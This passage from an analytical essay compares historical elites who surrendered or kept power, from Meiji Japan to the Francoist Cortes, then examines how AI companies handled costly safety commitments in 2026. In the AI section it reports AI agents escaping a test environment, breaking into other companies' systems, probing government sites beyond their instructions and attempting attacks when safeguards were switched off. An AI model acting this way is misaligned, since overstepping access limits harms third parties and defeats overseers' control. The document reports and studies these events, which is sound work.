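Francis I, the Habsburg emperor until 1835, had a personal reason to fear revolution, since French revolutionaries had guillotined his aunt, Marie Antoinette. Acemoglu and Robinson quote historians who say he opposed industry because factories would create a class of urban workers, whom his officials saw as carriers of revolutionary ideas. He refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

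Nicholas I, who became tsar of Russia in 1825 and faced an attempted coup within weeks, had similar fears. His government expected that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. His finance minister, Yegor Kankrin, complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel".

Acemoglu and Robinson explain both cases by the political replacement effect. They add that landowners in these empires still lived off peasants' forced labour, so they had more to lose than landowners in Britain or Germany. The tsar's fears were reasonable, since strikes by new factory workers helped to bring on the revolution of 1905 once Russia did industrialise. But blocking industrialisation did not save the Habsburg system from revolution, which broke out in Vienna in 1848.

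The two courts resisted less thoroughly than this account implies. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas, but it built at least three. Nicholas ordered the line from St Petersburg to Moscow against the advice of Kankrin and other ministers. Another line joined Warsaw to the Austrian border in 1848, and the next year a Russian corps travelled by rail from Poland to help the Habsburgs crush a revolution in Hungary. Some economic historians think Austria's industrial growth started well before 1848. Threatened rulers may therefore be more likely to steer a technology towards uses that help them than to ban it outright.

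Russia changed its policy after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale. This fits the model's prediction that foreign threats discourage blocking. The timing is worrying, though, because Britain and France had been ahead of Russia in industry for decades, and the court acted only after Russia lost to them.

### Japan's domain lords and samurai

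Before 1868 a military ruler, the shogun, dominated Japan, but more than 250 hereditary lords governed their own domains. Their warriors, the samurai, had become salaried officials. The United States sent warships in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogun's government lost much of its authority by giving in.

In 1867 the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, handed his powers back to the emperor. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, explains that Yoshinobu expected to keep control and hoped to be the leading figure in a new assembly of lords. Samurai from the Satsuma and Chōshū domains stopped this with a coup a few months later and then defeated his supporters in a civil war.

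The new government abolished the domains in 1871. *Prefectures, Power, and Centralization*, an article on Nippon.com, describes how a few officials planned this in secret after bringing 8,000 soldiers to Tokyo. Two of the government's most senior members learned of the plan only two days beforehand. On 29 August the emperor told the lords in Tokyo that their domains no longer existed. None of the lords fought back, although one domain, Kishū, had a modern standing army of 7,000 men.

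The lords gave up their domains partly because of the soldiers and partly because of debt. More than three quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three years' revenue. Yamada cites the historian Hiroki Ochiai, who thinks many lords were glad to escape these debts. The government took over the debts, let the lords keep their private wealth, and gave them pensions and noble titles. Some small domains had asked to be abolished because they could not pay their samurai. In the simplified model, office was no longer worth much to these lords, so they did not need a large payment to leave it.

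The samurai did much worse. In 1871 the government promised to keep paying their hereditary stipends, which probably did a lot to prevent a rebellion. But the stipends took up more than 30% of state spending. In 1873 the government began to offer cash and bonds to those who would give them up, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory. The interest on the bonds was too low for most of the roughly 400,000 samurai households to live on, and some lost as much as three quarters of their income. This was a case of the commitment problem, because the government broke its promise after five years, once it was strong enough to do so.

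Four major revolts followed within a year. More than 30,000 former samurai joined the largest, in Satsuma. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, had helped plan the abolition of the domains and told his colleagues that they would crush any domain that objected.

The revolts failed because most samurai stayed out of them. Yamada attributes this to elite redeployment, his term for the government finding new and productive work for members of the old elite who had money or skills. About 30% of former samurai got jobs in the new state, where they initially held nearly 80% of public posts. Others opened schools or started businesses with government loans. A survey of 342 such businesses found that only 46% clearly made money, but even the failures may have kept people busy while they adjusted. The policy favoured those who could have led a rebellion, and many of those who lost the most got very little.

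Acemoglu and Robinson treat Japan as a clear case of reform under foreign threat. Yamada objects that other countries faced similar threats and failed to reform. He seems right that the threat alone doesn't explain the reform. It can explain why so many Japanese leaders wanted a stronger state, but the debts, the soldiers and the pensions better explain why the lords gave up power without resisting.

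### The House of Lords

In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, British landowners could tolerate industry partly because the House of Lords protected them. Its members, mostly hereditary peers, could veto any law. In 1909 they vetoed a budget that taxed land, and the Liberal government set out to remove their veto.

The government won two elections in 1910, but the Lords still had to approve the bill that would weaken them. King George V had secretly promised the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, that he would create enough new Liberal peers to pass it, possibly several hundred. Asquith revealed the promise in July 1911. The Conservative leader in the Lords then advised his side to abstain, and on 10 August the bill passed by 131 votes to 114. It needed the votes of 37 Conservative peers, most of whom disliked it.

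Historians mostly attribute the Lords' surrender to the king's promise to create hundreds of Liberal peers if they rejected the bill. The bill let the Lords delay most laws for about two years, whereas the new peers would have given the Liberals control of the chamber at once. If a Conservative peer valued the full veto at 100, the power of delay at 60, and a seat in a chamber full of Liberals at 10, he would do better by giving way if the chance that the king would keep his promise was above about 44%. Many of the 114 peers who voted against the bill thought the threat was a bluff.

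The peers kept their titles and estates, and hereditary peers kept an automatic right to sit in the Lords until 1999. The Lords also kept a valuable power to delay bills, which they used to hold up self-government for Ireland until 1914, when the First World War intervened.

### The Francoist Cortes

Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in November 1975. According to Time magazine, voters had chosen less than a fifth of the deputies in his parliament, the Cortes. A year after his death, the Cortes approved a law that replaced it with an elected parliament. *El cambio político en la transición española* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 2012) gives the count as 425 to 59, with 13 abstentions and 34 of the 531 members absent.

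The same members had resisted much milder reforms. In July 1976, 175 of them voted against making it legal to belong to a political party, and another 57 abstained. That much opposition would have defeated the November law, which needed a two-thirds majority.

Sánchez-Cuenca finds most of the usual explanations weak. The members understood what they were voting for, because the country had debated the law for two months and its opponents had warned that it would dismantle the regime. Stories that the government blackmailed members cannot explain such a large majority. It is also unlikely that so many became democrats in five months. Sánchez-Cuenca finds no sign that Adolfo Suárez, the new prime minister, threatened to side with the democratic opposition, as another theory claims, and the opposition itself rejected the law.

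His own explanation is that most members wanted to be on the winning side, whichever it was. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs a member 40, and that voting for a reform they dislike costs them 10. If *p* is their estimate of the chance that the reform will pass, they vote for it when

40*p* > 40(1 − *p*) + 10,

which means when *p* is above 0.625. If they dislike the reform twice as much, the threshold rises only to 0.75. A more radical reform can therefore succeed where a milder one failed, as long as it looks more certain to pass.

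Several things made the November law look certain to pass. It was a single bill, so members could not support one part and reject another. The king had chosen Suárez himself, and army commanders had accepted the plan at a meeting in September. The leaders of the People's Alliance, a new right-wing party, persuaded many of their followers to support the bill after the government agreed to election rules they expected to favour the party.

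The voting record gives some support to this explanation. Sánchez-Cuenca separates the 72 members who voted no or abstained in November from the other 459, who include the 34 absent. Of the 459, 269 had never opposed a reform and 190 had opposed at least one earlier in the year. These two groups were similar in age, length of service and how they had gained their seats, while the 72 were clearly different. This pattern would be expected if the 190 had changed their guess about the outcome and not their beliefs, though Sánchez-Cuenca admits that the statistics are not conclusive.

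*The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes* (Sánchez Navarro, 1990) puts more weight on the members' habit of obeying the government, on a younger generation that had not fought in the civil war, and on hopes of a new career. Obedience cannot be the full explanation, given the vote in July. Careers clearly mattered to some members. When one joked that all his colleagues were wondering which election rules would bring them back, the chamber laughed and applauded.

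Most members of the Francoist Cortes did not return to parliament after the 1977 election. Sánchez-Cuenca counts 85 who ran for the People's Alliance or for Suárez's party, the Union of the Democratic Centre, and 37 who won seats. Sánchez Navarro puts the number who won seats at about 80, close to the 77 that Sánchez-Cuenca reaches by including people who had sat in earlier Francoist parliaments. The People's Alliance had expected to win the election, but only 10 of its 54 candidates from the Cortes were elected, and the man who had negotiated the election rules for the party was not among them.

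### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what price. By the mid-1970s most economists thought it kept fares too high. Flights within California and Texas, which the board did not control, were much cheaper. In 1977 President Carter made Alfred Kahn, an economist who shared their view, the board's chairman.

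Kahn let airlines cut fares and open new routes, and pressed Congress to go further. In October 1978 Congress passed a law that removed the board's powers in stages and closed it at the end of 1984. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued in 1985 that economists' ideas brought this about, because politicians of both parties adopted them even though most airlines were opposed at first. Others think regulation had stopped being profitable for the airlines, so they defended it less fiercely.

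Kahn is the best example of stewardship among the six cases, since he used his control of an agency to end it for the public's benefit. But he lost little by doing so. He left the board the month the law passed, to advise Carter on inflation, and later went back to his university. In the terms used earlier, *S* was probably greater than *w* × *T*. He was very likely sincere, since he had argued for more competition before he took the job, but his case is weak evidence of what a career official with nowhere else to go would have done.

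### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the system worked, the United States would get rid of its bombs.

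The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy the bombs and agree on controls later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

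Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Early American accounts blamed Soviet secrecy. Later critics replied that the plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had the bombs and the knowledge to make more. David Holloway's research on the Soviet side suggests that no version would have worked, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. In either account there was a commitment problem, because whichever side moved first would have had to rely on the other to keep its promise, with no higher authority to enforce it.

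### What the cases have in common

The table separates Japan's lords from its samurai because they fared very differently. An outside override is an outsider's power to force a decision on an institution or to end it.

| Case | Foreign threat | Outside override | Compensation | Leaders' prospects afterwards | Belief in the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian and Russian courts (blocked) | Weak until the Crimean War | None | None | Poor | Little |
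| Japan's lords (gave way) | Strong | Government troops | Debt relief, pensions, titles | Good | Some |
| Japan's samurai (mostly gave way) | Strong | Government troops | Bonds; jobs and loans for some | Good for the skilled | Strong among reformers, weak elsewhere |
| House of Lords (gave way) | None | The king's power to create peers | A power of delay | Good | Little |
| Francoist Cortes (gave way) | None | Partial: king and army | Favourable election rules | Safe, but few kept seats | Mixed |
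| Civil Aeronautics Board (gave way) | None | President and Congress | None | Good for Kahn | Strong at the top |
| Baruch Plan (no agreement) | Strong on both sides | None | Shared use of atomic energy | Leaders would have kept office | Little trust |

In every case where the people in power gave way, someone outside could at least partly override them, and their leaders could expect a safe and often comfortable life afterwards. Both conditions were missing in Austria and Russia, and the first was missing in the case of the Baruch Plan. There are too few cases to tell which condition matters more.

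The override was weakest in Spain, where nobody could legally force the members of the Cortes to vote yes. Their vote is the closest of these cases to a whole institution giving up power voluntarily. The House of Lords is at the other extreme because its members stood to lose whichever way they voted.

Those who voted for reform did not have to believe in it. Few of the Conservative peers did, and many members of the Cortes probably did not either. Mistaken optimism may have helped more. Yoshinobu expected to lead the new Japan, and the People's Alliance expected to govern the new Spain. Both would have had more reason to resist if they had known the outcome. Reformers gained a lot from these hopes without giving anything up, but nobody designing a handover could count on them.

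### Where the cases contradict the models

Foreign threats played a smaller part than the formal model would suggest. Only the Japanese gave way under a foreign threat. In 1946 the threat had the opposite effect, since each side wanted the bomb because the other might have it. The model predicts that rivalry encourages adopting a technology, which it did, but rivalry is also a reason to refuse to hand a technology over to somebody else.

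The models also represent the ruler as one person with one set of interests. This works fairly well for Francis and Nicholas but badly for the Cortes, where each member's choice depended on guesses about what the others would do. The Cortes rejected a mild reform and then accepted a more radical one five months later, which a single ruler would be unlikely to do.

Older and longer-serving members of the Cortes were more likely to withhold their support. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that they had no time left for a career in the new system and were more attached to the old one. The result was unexpected because in Acemoglu's Nobel lecture impatient elites are less likely to block change, which suggested that leaders near the end of their careers would be too. But the order of gains and losses in Spain differed from the order in the lecture. Members lost their seats first and could hope for new ones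 only afterwards, so a short horizon made blocking more attractive.

In 1871 the samurai accepted a promise that nobody could enforce, which is a puzzle for the theory of commitment. But the promise only had to look better than rebelling, and a rebellion would have had to defeat the government's army with forces scattered across hundreds of domains.

### How far to trust the comparison

Four of these cases ended in surrender, but they are famous because of how they ended, so they don't show how often rulers give way. An assembly that quietly weakened a reform until it was harmless would attract much less attention than one that voted to abolish itself.

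Motives are also hard to establish. Miguel Primo de Rivera helped present the 1976 law to the Cortes. A few months before, he had voted against legalising party membership and signed a protest by hardliners. In his memoirs, he leaves out this opposition and describes his November vote as consistent with a path he had followed since 1964. Much of what we know about why people gave up power comes from accounts they gave after they knew which side had won.

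Most of the leaders who gave way also lived well afterwards. Yoshinobu retired and eventually received one of the highest titles in the new nobility. The last Russian tsar, whose family held on to power for much longer, was shot in 1918 along with his wife and children. These cases don't show whether leaders who expected a fate like the tsar's would ever step aside.

### If the replacement is an AI system

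Japan's new government gave jobs to samurai because it needed people who could run a country. Officials replaced by an AI system would not have this advantage if the system could do all of their work. Their income and status would then depend only on a promise to maintain them, and the samurai's stipends show that such a promise may not last once its recipients have lost their power. Former officials who could still vote would be in a stronger position if elections still determined who governed.

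A mistake in handing power to AI would also be harder to recover from. The People's Alliance badly misjudged the 1977 election, but its successor won power in 1996 because Spain kept holding elections. The Lords lost their powers over most of a century, so each side could see the results of one step before the next. If a handover to AI cannot be reversed, neither the ruler nor the public can correct a bad decision. Refusing an irreversible handover is therefore weaker evidence of selfishness than refusing a reform that a later government could repeal.

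Legislatures can override tax agencies, but a national government with transformative AI might have nobody in George V's position to override it. If anyone could, it would probably be a rival state, the company that built the system or the system itself. Even a government with pure motives would have good reason not to trust any of them with that power.

Institutions may also give in too easily. Sánchez-Cuenca took his explanation from the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff, who studied two parliaments that voted to hand their powers to a dictator. The German Reichstag gave its powers to Hitler in March 1933, by 444 votes to 94, and the French parliament gave its powers to Marshal Pétain in July 1940, by 569 to 80. Fear of punishment probably played a larger part in Germany and France than in Spain, but in all three cases members watched each other for signs of what the majority would do. A parliament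 deciding whether to hand its powers to an AI system might give them up in the same way, with many members privately doubtful and each assuming the others had made up their minds.

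## What AI companies have done when safety limits became costly

AI companies have promised to stop, slow down or even help a rival under certain conditions. In 2026, one of those conditions was met and others came close. Keeping such a promise is good evidence of stewardship only if it put the company's position at risk, and a company that dropped one can be suspected of self-preservation only if it had no better reason.

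### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited this clause and the company's cap on shareholders' returns as ways of aligning its incentives with a good outcome.

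In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise (Euronews, 2026), although the charter page still included it in June. Euronews linked OpenAI's new emphasis to a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that AGI "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the "ring of power". OpenAI made the promise in 2018 even though the same charter warned against concentrating power, a concern that might make it seem a mistake to help a single project reach AGI.

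OpenAI's position had changed much more. In 2018 it was a research organisation that published most of its work, and by 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors were unlikely to welcome a promise to hand the lead to Anthropic. The event that would trigger this promise had also come closer. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about AGI arriving by September.

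OpenAI could have kept the promise on paper at no cost, because it alone would have judged whether a rival was safety-conscious.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest early investor, once had a similar limit, which *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces through the companies' announcements. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once AGI existed.

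Microsoft was to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Under a 2023 agreement that The Information later reported, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay it in full, which made the limit much less costly for Microsoft.

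OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. But the revision also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models built after AGI, so the panel's verdict would have mattered less than before.

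In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they signed new terms that continue OpenAI's payments to Microsoft to 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it is. OpenAI (2026) gave flexibility, certainty and predictability as the reasons for the change. It can now sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive.

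The clause limited who could profit from AGI but not how dangerous AGI could be, so its end is weak evidence about how AI companies treat safety limits. But both companies gained from the new terms, and no one in the negotiation defended the clause's original purpose, which was to keep AGI out of an investor's hands.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if it could not provide them in time. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

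Anthropic (2026) credits the rules with making it develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, part of the safeguards it activated in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

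On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It kept its existing safeguards but dropped the language implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. It also turned the hardest requirements, such as security against state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry. It gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.
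- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might find the higher levels of protection impossible to achieve.

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

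Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it withdrew the pledge before the pledge could force it to stop. But at least one threshold was close. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses when it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from a model with goals of its own. Two weeks later, the new policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

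The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because a company with a pledge that would hurt it too much to keep has a reason to deny that its model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. That loss of trust matters even if Anthropic was being honest, because companies that cannot rely on each other's promises will find it harder to slow down together.

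The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so a delay would do it little harm. The second is when every competitor at that level has made a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic must then match their precautions before it continues. This second delay could make Anthropic fall behind, but it applies only if there is strong evidence about every competitor, which will be hard to get. Anthropic later added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

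In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February change. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Anthropic's best defence, given in its February policy, is that a careful developer who stops will lose the ability to do safety research and influence the others.

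### OpenAI's Preparedness team and the Astra delay

OpenAI has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework, and created a Preparedness team to assess whether its models pose catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI disputed this in a reply to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026): "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

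According to both accounts, different senior staff now handle different risks. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on self-improving AI. OpenAI described the change, which came before an expected sale of shares, as streamlining. OpenAI had already dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Earlier in 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved that team's seven members elsewhere.

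Specialists who work beside the engineers may catch more problems than a separate team whose reports nobody acts on, but outsiders can no longer hold one named team responsible. After the reorganisation, OpenAI still acted on its framework the first time a model reached the highest level.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It then paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. On 7 August OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow Astra's development as its framework required, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios,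 2026).

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the limit delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI took this step alone. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted.

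OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when OpenAI switched off its safeguards, and Astra never did.

This is the clearest case of an AI company keeping a safety limit that had begun to put it at a disadvantage, though the delay was short enough that OpenAI probably did not risk its place in the industry. OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It also had selfish reasons to slow down, since the break-in had alarmed politicians and several of its safety leaders had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have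 left without a pause.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

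### What employees think

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build tools for slowing or pausing AI development, though they did not call for a pause, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In a statement that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, they argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree about much else.

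Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

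Anthropic is right about this, which makes it hard to tell why a company has withheld a model. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales, but it can still use that model to build the next one, and rivals cannot copy or study the current one. A company that cared only about winning might therefore also withhold its best model.

Employees' opinions are better evidence than official statements in one respect, because employees who own shares in the company lose money by calling its products unsafe. But the employees most worried about safety are probably also the most likely to talk to reporters.

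### Proposals for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how capable models are by how well they predict text. The model assigns a probability *p* to each word or part of a word in a text, given what comes before it. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Both are lower for better models. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

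Pachocki also published how the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the concern. OpenAI made this small sacrifice without waiting for others to agree.

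On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as those safeguards improve. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

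Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within a week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures too and offered to collaborate, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could still make its models more capable at that stage.

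The leading company would lose the most from a shared limit, because the others could catch up while it waited. If OpenAI leads, it would be giving something up, although demanding safeguards might also keep out newcomers who could not afford them. OpenAI has given up almost nothing so far by proposing a limit, because none exists yet. An agreement between competitors might also have to satisfy antitrust law.

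### Three explanations

The companies dropped three limits before any of them took effect, and OpenAI kept the one that did:

| Limit | Had it taken effect? | Main cost of keeping it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival | No | Its place as a leading company | Left it out of its 2026 principles |
| Microsoft's loss of rights at AGI | No | Uncertainty for both companies | Ended it by agreement |
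| Anthropic's pledge to pause | No, but a threshold was near | Falling behind rivals | Withdrew it |
| OpenAI's critical threshold | Yes, in August 2026 | A delay of about four weeks | Kept it |

Anthropic also kept limits on military uses of its models at a much higher cost, in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Self-preservation fits the dropping of all three limits, since each could have hurt the company but none had. It fits the charter promise best, because OpenAI wrote that promise out of fear of a race, and fiercer competition made it more useful to the public.

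Competition is a better explanation in the case of Anthropic's pledge, but whether a lone pause is useless depends on how risky each company is and how the pause would affect rivals. Suppose Anthropic and one rival each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 19%, and it falls to 10% if Anthropic stops. A pause would make the public less safe only if it raised the rival's risk above 19%, perhaps because the rival no longer had a careful competitor to imitate. If Anthropic's risk were 1%, the overall risk would be 10.9%, so even a slight increase in the rival's risk could justify carrying on. The argument is therefore strongest for a company that is much safer than its rivals, which every company has an incentive to believe it is.

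The competition explanation also predicts that companies will welcome limits that bind everyone, and they have, at least in words. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, which it did in June 2026. But Williams and Freund, writing in March, thought that Anthropic was lobbying for regulation less than its own argument required. OpenAI's August pause shows that a company can stop part of its work on its own for a few weeks and still release a leading model soon afterwards, but not that it could stop for a year.

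Companies may also have honestly changed their minds. Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous tests is believable, because its biological trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it had results. However, the companies were not becoming less worried about AI. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If the companies had only changed their view of the danger, their promises should have become stricter. Anthropic could still have honestly changed its mind about whether safety promises do any good when one company makes them alone.

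Competition and self-preservation are hard to separate here, because a company that wants to survive will readily accept the argument that stopping alone helps nobody. A better test would be whether a company with a clear lead and a dangerous model waits, as Anthropic has promised to do.

### Rivals and the companies' own systems

In all these cases, the companies were responding to competitors, to investors, or to agents that had broken into somebody else's computers. They have said much less about AI systems taking over their own work, although this is well under way. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. The Next Web reported in September that AI systems at OpenAI do 3.1 days of work for each day a researcher works. According to Fortune (2026), several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems,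 because agents now deal with many of those problems.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. As in the IRS pilot, though, that authority may give people less real control as the agents do more of the work behind each decision.

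None of these episodes involves a company slowing the automation of its own research to keep its people in charge. Anthropic's threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher came closest to such a limit, but Anthropic removed it when it became hard to rule out that a model had reached it. Even a company determined to survive has little immediate reason to resist this automation, because research agents help it compete with its rivals, and the executives who would have to stop the agents would be among the last people to be replaced.

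Leaders of both companies now describe the danger openly. Kaplan wrote that, given the uncertainty about alignment, AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Altman and Brockman warned that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its research AI does, how well it can oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data. The figures could let outsiders check whether Anthropic slows its agents down when its oversight of them falls behind, though they do not impose any limits themselves.

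## What governments have done when AI threatened their control

In March 2026 the US government punished an AI company for limiting what the military could do with its models. Almost seven months later the government left the safety of the most advanced models largely to the companies that make them. Since 2023 China has controlled what chatbots may tell the public. Its police, meanwhile, have bought AI that helps them control protest.

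### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the US military under terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later court opinion that gives these dates.

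President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, MeriTalk reported. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court in May that the US government typically reserves the supply-risk label for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). He argued that if Claude did not suit the military, the Pentagon could simply stop buying it.

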